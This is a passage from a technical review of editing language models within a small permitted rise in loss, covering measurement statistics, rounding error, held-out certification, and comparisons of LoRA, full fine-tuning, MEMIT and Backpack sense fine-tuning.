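The expected rise b is therefore about half the average of δ², which is also the KL divergence between the models. The variance of the rise is about the average of δ² itself, or 2b. Over n tokens the standard error is √(2b/n), and setting this equal to b/3 gives

$$n = \frac{18}{b}$$

At a base loss of 3.0, this is 6,000 tokens for ε = 0.001, 60,000 for 0.0001 and 600,000 for 0.00001.

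A standard error of b/3 is enough to detect a rise of b, but it makes it hard to certify that a model is within budget. To be 95% confident that the true rise is below b, the measured rise plus 1.64 standard errors must be below b, so the measured rise can be at most 45% of the budget. With ten times as much text, this limit rises to 83%. A researcher who checks only whether the measured ratio is below 1 + ε will accept a model exactly at the limit about half the time, along with some models beyond it.

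Failing to find a significant rise in loss doesn't show that an edited model is within budget, since a small enough sample will rarely reveal a rise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, in which the researcher fixes a bound in advance and has to show that the difference lies within it. A degradation budget is a one-sided version of such a bound.

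Real edits need more than 18/b tokens of text, partly because gains and losses cancel in the mean but not in the variance. In the earlier example of two contexts whose losses moved by 0.1 nats in opposite directions, the net rise is zero but the variance is 0.01. Reaching a standard error of 0.0001 nats, a third of the middle budget, would take a million tokens instead of 60,000. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) gives a real example of a large gap between the rise in loss and the KL divergence. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 differ by only 0.038 nats in loss on Wikipedia text, but the KL divergence between them is 0.197. Their developers trained them separately, so an edited model should be much closer to its base model than these two are to each other, but its rise in loss and KL divergence may still differ.

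Concentrated damage is harder to measure because a sample can miss it entirely. Suppose an edit uses up the middle budget by making 100 tokens in every million 3 nats worse each, and that these 100 tokens come from ten documents about the edited subject. A sample of 60,000 tokens would contain 0.6 such documents on average, and about 55% of samples would contain none. In those samples, the measured rise and its estimated standard error would both be zero, so the edit would wrongly appear certain to have done no harm. Using several million tokens would fix this, as would including extra documents about the subject and weighting them by their true frequency.

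Changing most of a model's weights can still affect some tokens much more than others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a model's predictions on mathematics problems with those of a version compressed to 3 bits per weight. The predictions diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction, and hardly at all at the tokens in the calculation itself.

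Tokens from the same document aren't independent observations either. Miller's clustered standard error adds the products of deviations within each group, so it grows when members of a group deviate in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was about three times the ordinary standard error, which takes nine times as much data to offset. For a degradation budget, one would sum the differences in loss within each document and treat each document as one observation. Many evaluations omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

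### Rounding error

Hewitt and colleagues ran Pythia and GPT-J in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and the Backpack in 32-bit arithmetic. Bfloat16 stores only 7 bits of the fraction, so the next number after 3.0 is about 3.0156. That step is 52 times the middle budget. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1.0 in both bfloat16 and float16, the other common 16-bit format. If software stored the loss ratio in either format, a model with a ratio of 1.00012 would appear to be within every budget.

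Converting to 32 bits before averaging avoids that error, but the model has usually computed its logits in 16 bits already. In bfloat16, a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. If the two models' rounding errors were independent, those in the correct token's logit alone would add about 0.0002 nats to the standard error over 60,000 tokens, twice the target of b/3 in the calculation above. The real figure is probably lower, because the two models' logits are nearly equal and often round the same way.

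Hardware also adds variation. Floating-point addition gives slightly different results in different orders, and the order depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many texts they process at once. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 such configurations. In bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations. In 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. Much of the variation arises because one changed token alters everything the model writes afterwards. This can't happen when loss is measured on a fixed text, so loss should vary far less, but the budgets are small enough that the remaining variation may still matter.

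A quick check is to score the unedited model twice, with different batch sizes or on different hardware, and treat the second run as the edited model. The ratio should be 1, and a budget smaller than the deviation from 1 is meaningless on that equipment. Yuan and colleagues also suggest reducing the variation by storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all the computation in 32.

At the tightest budget, ε = 0.00001, rounding error in the final sum can matter. A million token losses of about 3.0 nats add up to 3 million, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.25 apart. If a program adds the losses one by one in 32 bits, the accumulated rounding error could plausibly reach tens of nats, and the budget allows a total change of only 30 nats. The program can avoid this problem by subtracting the original model's loss from the edited model's loss on each token, then summing the differences in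 64 bits.

Rounding can also erase part of an edit. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step that changes such a weight by less than 0.00006 has no effect. Hewitt and colleagues sampled learning rates for full fine-tuning from about 0.000000003 to 0.0001. Their optimiser, a form of Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Unless the software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, most of that range would leave weights of this size unchanged, and full fine-tuning might look weaker under a tight budget than it is. Precision did affect another of their methods, MEMIT, which they ran on Pythia in float16, a format that stores 10 bits of the fraction, because it performed badly in bfloat16.

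Budgets on KL divergence are even harder to measure reliably. The divergence shrinks with the square of the change, but the usual formulas compute it from much larger numbers that nearly cancel. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the formulas in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, against certified exact values. For simple distributions with a true divergence near 0.0000001, over 85% of the 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1%. In float16 the same happened near 0.001, which is larger than the middle budget would be if it were set in KL divergence. At still smaller divergences, about 30% of the results were negative. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, can bias an average upwards because it removes some of the errors that are too low and keeps those that are too high.

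Yang and colleagues also found that some of the error comes from the rounded log-probabilities that programs pass to the KL function. Improving the function can't remove this error, so they compute the divergence directly from the logits. Such rounding also makes it risky to save the base model's predictions in compact form. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calculates that for a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, full distributions in 16 bits take about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million tokens. Doubling the precision would double the storage, so for a tight KL budget it may be easier to run the base model again.

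### Separate texts for training, choosing and certifying

Hewitt and colleagues used one portion of OpenWebText for the KL penalty during training and a separate portion to test whether the edited model was in the ball. The penalty specifically limits drift on the first portion, so testing on the same texts could be too lenient.

Choosing among checkpoints can cause a similar bias. Hewitt and colleagues trained for up to 10 epochs (passes over the edit examples) and kept the last epoch at which the model was still in the ball. If the same procedure picked an earlier epoch on a separate validation set of edits, they used that one instead. They also tried 10 random combinations of settings for each task, model and method, and 25 for the Backpack. Using the same corpus to choose a checkpoint and to certify it favours checkpoints whose rise in loss happens to be underestimated.

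Suppose ten candidates each exceed the budget by 30%, and the standard error is a third of the budget. Each candidate then has an 18% chance of appearing to be within budget. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 87%. Because all ten are measured on the same text, their errors are correlated and the true chance is lower, but it's still above 18% unless the errors are identical. Falling back on the earlier validation epoch and using a larger corpus both reduce the bias.

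Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats a search over settings as a comparison of many models at once, which requires a correction for multiple comparisons as well as pairing. With the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, testing ten candidates would raise the required margin from 1.64 to 2.58 standard errors. Keeping the margin the same size in nats would then take about two and a half times as much text. It is simpler to set aside a third portion of the corpus. The researcher chooses a checkpoint using the second portion and tests only that checkpoint, once, on the third. If it fails, testing the runner-up on the same text would bring the bias back, so the next attempt needs either fresh text or the stricter margin.

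## Which methods win when the budget is tight?

When Hewitt and colleagues edited GPT-J, a different method came first at each loss budget ε. Full fine-tuning had the highest average score at ε = 0.001, and LoRA had the highest at 0.0001. At 0.00001, the highest score came from editing a model 35 times smaller and adding its change in predictions to GPT-J's. These experiments are still the main evidence on how editing methods rank under a fixed limit on loss, but some of the gaps between methods are small enough to be noise.

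### The six tasks

| Task | Wanted behaviour | What counts as success | Training examples / test texts | GPT-J before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Name a country's capital | Probability of at least 20% | 119 / 583 | 42.8% |
| Chief executives | Name a company's chief executive | Probability of at least 5% | 86 / 403 | 13.6% |
| Stereotypes | Avoid a stereotyped description of a group | Probability of at most 0.1% | 1,053 / 1,053 | 68.9% |
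| Pronouns | Balance "he" and "she" after a job title | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 | 20 / 360 | 13.6% |
| Verb agreement | Conjugate a rare verb correctly | Right form at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one | 240 / 360 | 54.5% |
| Recent entities | Know facts about newly prominent people and things | Probability of at least 5% | 76 / 486 | 47.8% |

In the stereotype task, the training statement is unwanted, such as that researchers are coldhearted, and the model should assign such descriptions a lower probability in natural sentences. The verb task trains on simple sentences about pilots who "screen" flight data and tests on sentences such as "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries", where a plural noun comes just before a singular verb.

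The task on recent entities is the least direct. For the singer Phoebe Bridgers, for example, the model trains on a GPT-4 paragraph about her and is tested on names from the opening of her Wikipedia article, such as her birthplace, Pasadena. The training paragraph may not mention those names, so a model could learn it perfectly and still do no better on the test.

All the scores below are gains in success rate, in percentage points. A text counts as a success only if the edit moves the probability across the threshold. For example, raising the probability of a capital from 1% to 19% doesn't count, but raising it from 19% to 21% does.

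### Separate examples for choosing and testing

Hewitt and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings (25 on the Backpack), training with each on a validation set of canonical examples and keeping the model from the last epoch inside the ball. They picked the combination with the highest success on the validation texts. Then they trained the base model afresh with those settings on a separate set of canonical examples and measured success on that set's texts. They report average scores over ten random seeds.

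This is stricter than the usual practice of holding back only the evaluation texts. The settings have to work for facts that weren't used to choose them, which is also what someone maintaining a model needs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that shows why this matters. The study found that earlier reports of parameter-efficient methods (which train only a small number of values, as LoRA does) matching full fine-tuning had used the same data to select checkpoints and report results, and had rarely tested significance.

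### LoRA, full fine-tuning and MEMIT on Pythia

The first comparison used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ε = 0.0001. LoRA did best on average, and fairly consistently across model sizes. Full fine-tuning did worst on average, and Hewitt and colleagues tentatively suggest this is because it cannot confine changes to part of the model. No method helped meaningfully with stereotypes or recent entities. The models below a billion parameters did very well on stereotypes and pronouns before editing, apparently because they had not yet learned the biases.

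LoRA and MEMIT changed the same kind of weights here, the matrices of the Transformer's feed-forward layers, so the comparison between them is mostly about how each method computes the change. It was also a comparison on terms that didn't suit MEMIT. Because MEMIT works at the subject's last token, it has to be told which words name the subject, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning need only the text. To put the methods on an equal footing, Hewitt and colleagues gave MEMIT the whole prompt as the "subject", for example "The capital of Romania is". They then ran it again on the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the real subject marked:

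| Task | Gain without subject labels | Gain with subject labels |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Chief executives | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Pronouns | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Verb agreement | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The average over these five tasks rises from 2.6 to 15.1. A likely reason is that without labels, MEMIT attaches the fact to the word "is" at the end of one phrase. A test paragraph that leads up to the capital differently may never produce a similar internal vector. With labels, MEMIT attaches the fact to "Romania", which appears in every test paragraph about the country.

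So the finding that LoRA beats MEMIT applies to edits given as plain text. Someone correcting a list of facts usually knows the subject of each, so MEMIT might be the better choice even under a tight budget. On GPT-J, which is about the same size as the largest Pythia model, LoRA gained 11.1 points on capitals and 16.6 on chief executives at the same ε. The comparison is only rough because the base models differ, but it gives no reason to expect LoRA to beat MEMIT with subject labels on factual edits.

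### The Backpack and sense fine-tuning

The Backpack is a language-model architecture that Hewitt and three co-authors introduced in 2023 to make a model's predictions easier to inspect and change. Hewitt and colleagues edited a version with 170 million parameters, which predicts the next token as follows:

1. Every token in the vocabulary has 16 *sense vectors*, each a list of 768 numbers. They stay the same wherever the token appears. There are 804,112 of them in all.
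2. A Transformer reads the text so far and gives a weight of zero or more to every sense of every token in it.
3. The model multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It takes the dot product of this sum with the embedding of each possible next token. These are the logits, which it converts into probabilities.

In symbols, the logit of token w at position t is

$$z_t(w) = \sum_{j\le t}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{tj\ell}\; E_w\cdot c(x_j)_\ell$$

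where c(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the j-th token, α is its weight and E_w is the embedding of w. All the influence of context is in the weights. If an editor adds a vector Δ to one sense, the logit of w changes by exactly α E_w·Δ for each occurrence of the token, and predictions in texts without that token don't change at all. An ordinary Transformer offers no such guarantee, since almost any weight can affect almost any text.

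Sense fine-tuning uses this structure to keep an edit small. It first scores each sense c for each canonical example:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first term is the weight on the sense while the model predicts the target words. The second is the sense's average total weight in texts from R, a general text collection, multiplied by a constant λ (1,000 in most runs). A sense of "is" may matter to the example, but it scores low because it also gets weight in much other text. The method keeps the 5 to 12 highest-scoring senses for each example, pools them across examples and trains only those vectors, with the same KL penalty as the other fine-tuning methods. For capitals, the search selected eight senses per example in the two looser balls, so training changed at most 952 vectors, or 0.12% of the total.

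What a training step does is also easy to describe. When the aim is to make a word more probable, gradient descent moves each chosen sense in the direction

$$\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big(E_{y_t} - \sum_w p(w)\,E_w\Big)$$

which is towards the embedding of the target token y_t and away from the average embedding of what the model currently predicts. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method selects senses of "aur", a piece of the word "Nauru". After training, those senses add to the scores of "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren", whenever the Transformer gives them weight. Pieces of a small country's name are rare in most text, so the change can be fairly large while costing little average loss. But the boost takes no account of whether the text is asking for the capital, except through the weights, and sense fine-tuning did worse than the other methods on hard negatives at the two looser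 budgets.

### Carrying the edit over to GPT-J

GPT-J has no sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues instead fine-tuned the senses of the small Backpack and added its change in log-probabilities to GPT-J's at every token:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\big[\log p_{\text{after}}(w) - \log p_{\text{before}}(w)\big] + \text{const}$$

p_before and p_after are the Backpack's predictions before and after its edit, and β scales the change. *Teaching language models with canonical examples*, the earlier version of the work, calls this a product of experts.

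Suppose GPT-J gives Port Louis, treated as a single token, a probability of 6%, and the edit raises the Backpack's probability for it from 2% to 10%. If the edit scales down the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, β = 1 raises GPT-J's probability to about 26%, which passes the 20% threshold. With β = 0.5, it reaches only 13%.

The two models must divide text into the same tokens, which is why Hewitt and colleagues chose GPT-J. The extra computation is modest because sense fine-tuning doesn't change the Transformer inside the Backpack, so one pass through it provides the weights for both the old and the new senses. Although GPT-J's own weights don't change, the ball can still apply because it is defined by predictions.

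### Results at the three budgets

The table gives the average gain over the six tasks. For GPT-J, "senses" means the combination with the edited Backpack.

| ε | Backpack: full | Backpack: LoRA | Backpack: senses | GPT-J: full | GPT-J: LoRA | GPT-J: senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.7 | 3.4 | **8.6** | **11.5** | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **6.0** | 2.3 | **6.1** | 5.6 |
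| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **4.8** | 0.0 | 1.0 | **4.1** |

On the Backpack, sense fine-tuning wins at every budget. It also keeps 56% of its gain when the budget shrinks a hundredfold, while full fine-tuning keeps about 6% and LoRA 4%.

For verb agreement on the Backpack, the search chose the same learning rate for sense fine-tuning, 0.00235, at all three budgets. The gains were 16.4, 15.1 and 10.6 points, from the loosest budget to the tightest. Full fine-tuning gained about as much at the loosest budget, 16.7 points, with a learning rate of about 0.0000005. At the tightest budget, the search chose a rate 50 times lower for full fine-tuning, which kept the model within the budget but left it with no gain.

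The order of LoRA and full fine-tuning is less stable. LoRA won on Pythia, and on GPT-J at the two tighter budgets. Studies without a drift budget suggest that full fine-tuning learns slightly more but drifts further, which would put it at a disadvantage when the budget is tight. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on validation loss in all 72 comparisons across nine Qwen and Llama models, though LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, LoRA shifts a model's token predictions less than full fine-tuning does and causes less forgetting.

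That explanation doesn't fit the Backpack, where full fine-tuning had the higher average at all three budgets. At ε = 0.001, most of its lead came from chief executives, where it gained 5.3 points to LoRA's 0.4, and pronouns, where it gained 5.2 to LoRA's −0.9. LoRA's advantage at tight budgets therefore holds only for some models.

### How much of the ranking is noise?

Hewitt and colleagues give a standard error for each score over the ten seeds. The standard errors of the gaps below are calculated from these, assuming independent errors. On GPT-J at ε = 0.001, full fine-tuning leads LoRA by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5. At 0.0001, LoRA leads the Backpack combination by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.3. The methods in either pair could be tied. At 0.00001, the combination leads LoRA by 3.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3, which is far too large a gap to be seed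 noise.

Single tasks also decide the two close results. Without the pronoun task, LoRA would win at the loosest budget, by 11.8 to 9.4. Without the task on chief executives, the Backpack combination would win at the middle budget, by 6.6 to 4.0. At the tightest budget, the Backpack combination wins whichever task is removed. The data therefore support a more modest claim than a different winner at each budget: full fine-tuning keeps up with LoRA at the loosest budget but falls 3.8 points behind at the middle one, and the Backpack combination goes from 2.5 points behind LoRA at the loosest budget to 3.1 points ahead at the tightest.

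Any edit allowed under a tight budget is also allowed under a looser one, so the best attainable success can't fall as ε grows. This provides another check on the results. LoRA's score on chief executives with GPT-J dropped slightly, from 16.6 points to 16.0, but the standard errors are 0.6 and 0.5, so variation between seeds could explain it. Seed variation can't easily explain some of the other drops. Sense fine-tuning on the Backpack gained 1.6 points on chief executives at the tightest budget and only 0.6 at the middle one, with a standard error of 0.2 for each. LoRA's score on recent entities with GPT-J fell from 0.4 to −0.3 between the same two budgets, with standard errors of 0.1.

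Each seed repeats the training run with the same chosen settings, so these standard errors don't include chance variation in the search for settings. In the reversals, the settings that scored best on the validation texts seem to have done worse on the test examples. That is easy to believe for chief executives, where one point is about four of the 403 texts.

Negative gains have the same or a similar cause. Returning the base model unchanged would score zero, yet 14 of the 108 scores for the two models are below zero, most by less than a point. Errors of this size are too small to erase sense fine-tuning's lead on the Backpack, which is over five points at the middle budget, but they are as large as the gaps between the methods with similar scores on GPT-J.

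The learning-rate search was also much coarser for full fine-tuning and LoRA than for sense fine-tuning. For full fine-tuning and LoRA, the range spanned four and a half orders of magnitude. Ten random draws on GPT-J give about two per order of magnitude, so neighbouring draws typically differ by a factor of two or three. For sense fine-tuning, the range spanned two and a half orders of magnitude with 25 draws, or ten per order of magnitude.

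This matters more when the budget is small. If the loss rises with the square of the change in weights, cutting the budget tenfold means making that change about 3.2 times smaller, and the right learning rate may fall between two draws. LoRA is probably affected most. The survey of LoRA variants reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Hewitt and colleagues used the same ten draws to search over its rank and the layers it changed. On GPT-J, LoRA may therefore perform better at tight budgets than the table suggests. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic may also have held back full fine-tuning. On the Backpack, every method had 25 draws, so the number of draws can't explain sense fine-tuning's lead there.

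A more recent comparison suggests how much the choice of learning rate can inflate a method's ranking. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) ranked six such methods by how much they forgot in twelve settings. LoRA forgot least in nine of them. When each seed used the learning rate that did best on the other two seeds, LoRA still came first in eight settings, but its average rank worsened from 1.58 to 2.08.

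### A control that only one method had

On GPT-J, the Backpack combination could meet the budget more easily than fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tried values of β in steps of 0.1 and used the one closest to 1 that kept the combined model within the budget. They could stop fine-tuning GPT-J only at the end of an epoch, so a fine-tuning setting produced no usable edit if the first epoch took the model over the budget.

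The scores on chief executives look like a case of this. LoRA gained 16.6 points at ε = 0.0001 but 0.0 at 0.00001, where the standard error rounds to zero. All ten runs gained nothing, as one would expect if the procedure had returned a model very close to the base model. A weaker version of the successful edit might have fitted the tighter budget and kept some of the gain.

Scaling by β is also unusually well behaved. Write z for GPT-J's logits and d for the Backpack's change in log-probabilities. The loss on a token y is then

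$$\ln\sum_w e^{z_w+\beta d_w} - z_y - \beta d_y$$

The first term is a convex function of β and the others are constant or linear, so the average loss over the corpus is also convex. At β = 0 the combined model is the base model. So if some positive β meets the budget, every smaller positive β does too, and a simple search downwards from 1 can stop at the first β that meets it.

None of this affects the comparison on the Backpack itself, where all three methods followed the epoch rule.

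### Interpolating between base and edited weights

Any method that changes weights could have a similar control. Take the base parameters θ0 and the edited parameters θ, and form

$$\theta_s = (1-s)\,\theta_0 + s\,\theta, \qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

Weight interpolation gives the base model at s = 0 and the full edit at s = 1. It multiplies LoRA's learned correction and MEMIT's weight change by s. For sense fine-tuning, it is exactly equivalent to scaling by β, because the Backpack's logits are linear in its sense vectors. Moving those vectors a fraction s of the way to their edited values changes the logits by the same fraction. The GPT-J combination therefore already had the benefit of interpolating the Backpack's weights, while LoRA and full fine-tuning did not have the benefit of interpolation.

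Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, studied this kind of interpolation for edited image models. In one task, they edited a single layer of an image classifier to improve its recognition of vehicles on snow, then measured accuracy along the line between the original and edited weights. As accuracy on snowy scenes rose, accuracy on ImageNet, the general test of object recognition, usually fell, and the curve relating the two was roughly concave. On a concave curve, getting half of the improvement loses less than half as much general accuracy as the full edit. They saw the same pattern with rank-one edits and with a larger model, CLIP, after fine-tuning one layer to read digits or judge distances. Earlier work had shown it for fine-tuning the whole model. Brown and colleagues suggest interpolation as an alternative to stopping training early.

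They did not test language models, and a steady trade-off along the line isn't guaranteed. It can be proved when an edit changes only the last layer and the loss is convex, for much the same reason as with β. In other cases the trade-off may not be steady, particularly after training has moved the weights a long way, though edits under a tight budget probably don't move them far. The budget check measures the loss of each interpolated model directly, so an unsteady trade-off would make the search for s less efficient but wouldn't let a damaged model through.

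Near the base model, applying a fraction s of the weight change raises the loss by roughly gs + hs², where g comes from the slope of the loss and h from its curvature. If the slope is negligible, an edit that exceeds the budget tenfold fits at s = 0.32, and one that exceeds it a hundredfold fits at s = 0.1. If the slope dominates, those values fall to 0.1 and 0.01.

How much success remains also depends on the thresholds. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a capital from 5% to 60%, and its log-odds move in proportion to s. At s = 0.5 the probability is 22%, which still passes, but at s = 0.32 it is 13%, which fails. An edit can be scaled down and still pass only if it overshoots the threshold at full strength.

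A fair rerun of the GPT-J experiment would involve training each candidate to the end, finding the largest s that meets the budget, and comparing success at that point. Halving the interval ten times would fix s to within 0.001 and take ten passes over the reference corpus per candidate. A fresh portion of the corpus would then be needed to certify the result, because the search pushes each model to the limit of the budget. Another option is to interpolate predictions by adding β times the edit's change in log-probabilities to GPT-J's original log-probabilities. This preserves convexity for every method but requires running both the base and the edited GPT-J at inference.

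Whether interpolation would give LoRA the three points it needs to catch the Backpack combination at ε = 0.00001 is an open question.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the comparison on newer models. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) lists the work that has followed from the Backpack, including a Chinese version and a method for reducing gender bias in search, but no second comparison of editing methods within a loss budget.

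Skianis and colleagues come close to this for one task in their own experiments. They built Backpacks whose sense weights can be negative, so that context can count against a sense as well as for it. To reduce the gap between "he" and "she" after 20 job titles, they changed the weight on each title's most gendered sense while the model ran. In models of 170 million parameters, the strongest intervention cut the gap by 39.7% in the new design and by 31.4% in an ordinary Backpack. The interventions changed perplexity by less than 0.004, which at perplexities of 20 to 25 puts them inside the ball for ε = 0.0001. This agrees with the earlier finding that changes to a few senses raise average loss only a little. But the team trained only one model of each kind at each size for this test, and at 70 million parameters the ordinary Backpack did better for the same damage.

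They also compared an ordinary Backpack with a Transformer of the same size, about 70 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the Transformer had 21.09. The Backpack's loss is therefore 5% higher, a gap 500 times the middle budget. The degradation ball leaves this gap out because it compares each edited model only with its own base. Someone choosing between the two would have to weigh the Backpack's easier editing against the fact that it predicts worse even before editing. The combination with GPT-J avoids the problem because the large model stays unchanged.

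Adding sense vectors to an existing model is harder than training a model with them from the start. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) found that converting a small pretrained Transformer into a Backpack multiplied its perplexity by 9.5. The paper's method, ACROS, adds senses alongside the frozen model and keeps perplexity at about the original level. Sense fine-tuning on an ACROS model would be one way to update the 2024 comparison.

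Most current editing papers use different tests. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), for example, evaluates edits on CounterFact and on ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer pairs. It counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual test. But the prompts are short statements and questions, while the 2024 test for capitals used whole paragraphs.

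The closest successor on newer models is the work of Ikram and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They report that their method keeps average degradation across benchmarks below 1%. But they limit lost capability only approximately, by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. They also compare methods on benchmark scores after editing, when each method has done a different amount of damage, so their results don't show how the methods would rank at the same rise in loss.

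## How can an editor achieve more within the same budget?

An editor can get more from a fixed budget by moving the weights in directions where the general loss rises slowly. Near a minimum of that loss, a small change Δ in the parameters raises it by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where H is the curvature matrix, made up of the second derivatives of the general loss. Let g be the direction in parameter space that lowers the edit loss fastest. Then gᵀΔ is roughly how far the change lowers the edit loss, which we can call the gain. With a budget of b nats, the largest possible gain is

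$$\sqrt{2b\; g^\top H^{-1} g}$$

and the change that achieves it points along H⁻¹g. If H is diagonal, this means dividing each parameter's gradient by its curvature, so that the last bit of budget spent on each parameter buys the same gain.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and H = diag(100, 1), so the general loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first parameter than along the second. The edit gradient is g = (1, 1), and the budget is b = 0.005 nats, or an ε of about 0.0017 at a base loss of 3.0.

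| Step | Change in the parameters (b = 0.005) | Gain (b = 0.005) | Gain (b = 0.00005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00995 and 0.00995 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Without the steep direction | 0 and 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| Best possible | 0.0010 and 0.0995 | 0.1005 | 0.01005 |

The plain gradient step uses 99% of its budget on the first parameter, which provides only half of the gain. Leaving that parameter unchanged allows a change ten times larger in the second one, which brings the gain within 0.5% of the best possible. Ikram and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found trained networks have a few steep directions and many flat ones, so this approach should help in large models too.

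Leaving out the steep direction is a bad idea when the edit depends on it. With g = (1, 0.05) and the same budget, the best possible gain is 0.0112 and a plain gradient step achieves 0.0100, but a step that leaves out the steep direction achieves only 0.0050.

### Why rankings can still change with the budget

Loss rises with the square of the change to the model, so every gain in the table scales with √b, where b is the budget. A hundredfold smaller budget therefore cuts every gain tenfold, and the methods rank the same at every budget. In the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues, however, the leading method on GPT-J changed with ε, and sense fine-tuning on the Backpack kept 56% of its gain after a hundredfold cut, although the formula predicts 10%. The formula must leave out something that explains these results.

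Which editing method achieves more can depend on the size of the budget, possibly because the slope of the general loss is rarely zero at the base model. For example, if a gain of t raises the loss by 0.1t + 0.5t² nats under method A and by 2t² under method B, A has less curvature but a small positive slope at the start. With a budget of 0.05 nats, A gains 0.23 and B gains 0.16. With 0.005 nats, B gains more, at 0.050 to A's 0.041. If the slope were in the other direction, small changes would not raise the loss and might even lower it.

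Success thresholds can reverse the ranking of two methods when the budget changes, even if the loss increase is quadratic in the size of the edit. Suppose there are 100 test texts, and each passes if the log-probability of the right answer rises by at least 0.9 nats. One method raises it by 1.0 on every text, so all 100 pass. Another raises it by 4 on 20 texts and by 0.2 on the rest, so 20 pass. Cutting the budget tenfold divides these rises by about 3.2. The first method then raises the log-probability by only 0.32 on each text, so none pass, while the second still passes 20.

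Coarse learning-rate searches also leave an unpredictable share of the budget unused. If the next rate up is three times larger and only just exceeds the limit, the chosen rate uses about a ninth of the budget. With the same set of learning rates, a slightly tighter or looser limit might leave much less unused.

A method can also run out of useful things to learn. Once a model reliably completes "The capital of Mauritius is", further training on that sentence may not help it with a paragraph about the island, or may teach it to say "Port Louis" in the wrong places. A method that overfits in this way gains little from a looser budget, and its test score may fall. Sense fine-tuning for verb agreement may need little budget, since the search chose the same learning rate at all three budget sizes.

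### A penalty followed by a test

Hewitt and colleagues enforce their limit in two stages. During training, a KL penalty discourages drift from the base model, and afterwards a loss measurement decides which checkpoints count. The quadratic approximation shows what each stage contributes. If training maximises

$$g^\top\Delta - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

then the solution is Δ = H⁻¹g/λ. This has the best possible direction, whatever the value of λ. (Strictly, a KL penalty uses the curvature of the KL divergence, which can differ from that of the loss.) The penalty weight λ sets only the length of the change, and the amount of budget it spends is

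$$\frac{g^\top H^{-1} g}{2\lambda^2}$$

In the two-parameter example, a penalty weight of about 10 raises the loss by exactly the budget, 0.005 nats. If the edit gradient were twice as large, the same weight would raise the loss by 0.02 nats, four times the budget. A weight tuned on one set of edits can therefore exceed the budget on another, so the edited model still needs to be tested against the budget.

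A penalty also takes time to work. KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the base model, so the first training step is the plain gradient step. The penalty corrects the direction only as the model moves. If training stops after a few epochs, the change may still be far from the ideal direction.

Ikram and colleagues avoid the penalty because of the compute it takes. The reference texts usually far outnumber the edits, and training with a penalty requires running the model on some of those texts at every step.

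### A multiplier that responds to the loss

Instead of fixing the penalty weight, an editor can adjust it during training until the loss settles at the limit. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, do this for unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. They minimise a "forget" loss on the data to remove, subject to a ceiling on the loss for a set of data to retain:

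$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le (1+\alpha)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)$$

This is the condition for membership in the degradation ball, with α in place of ε and the retained data as the reference corpus.

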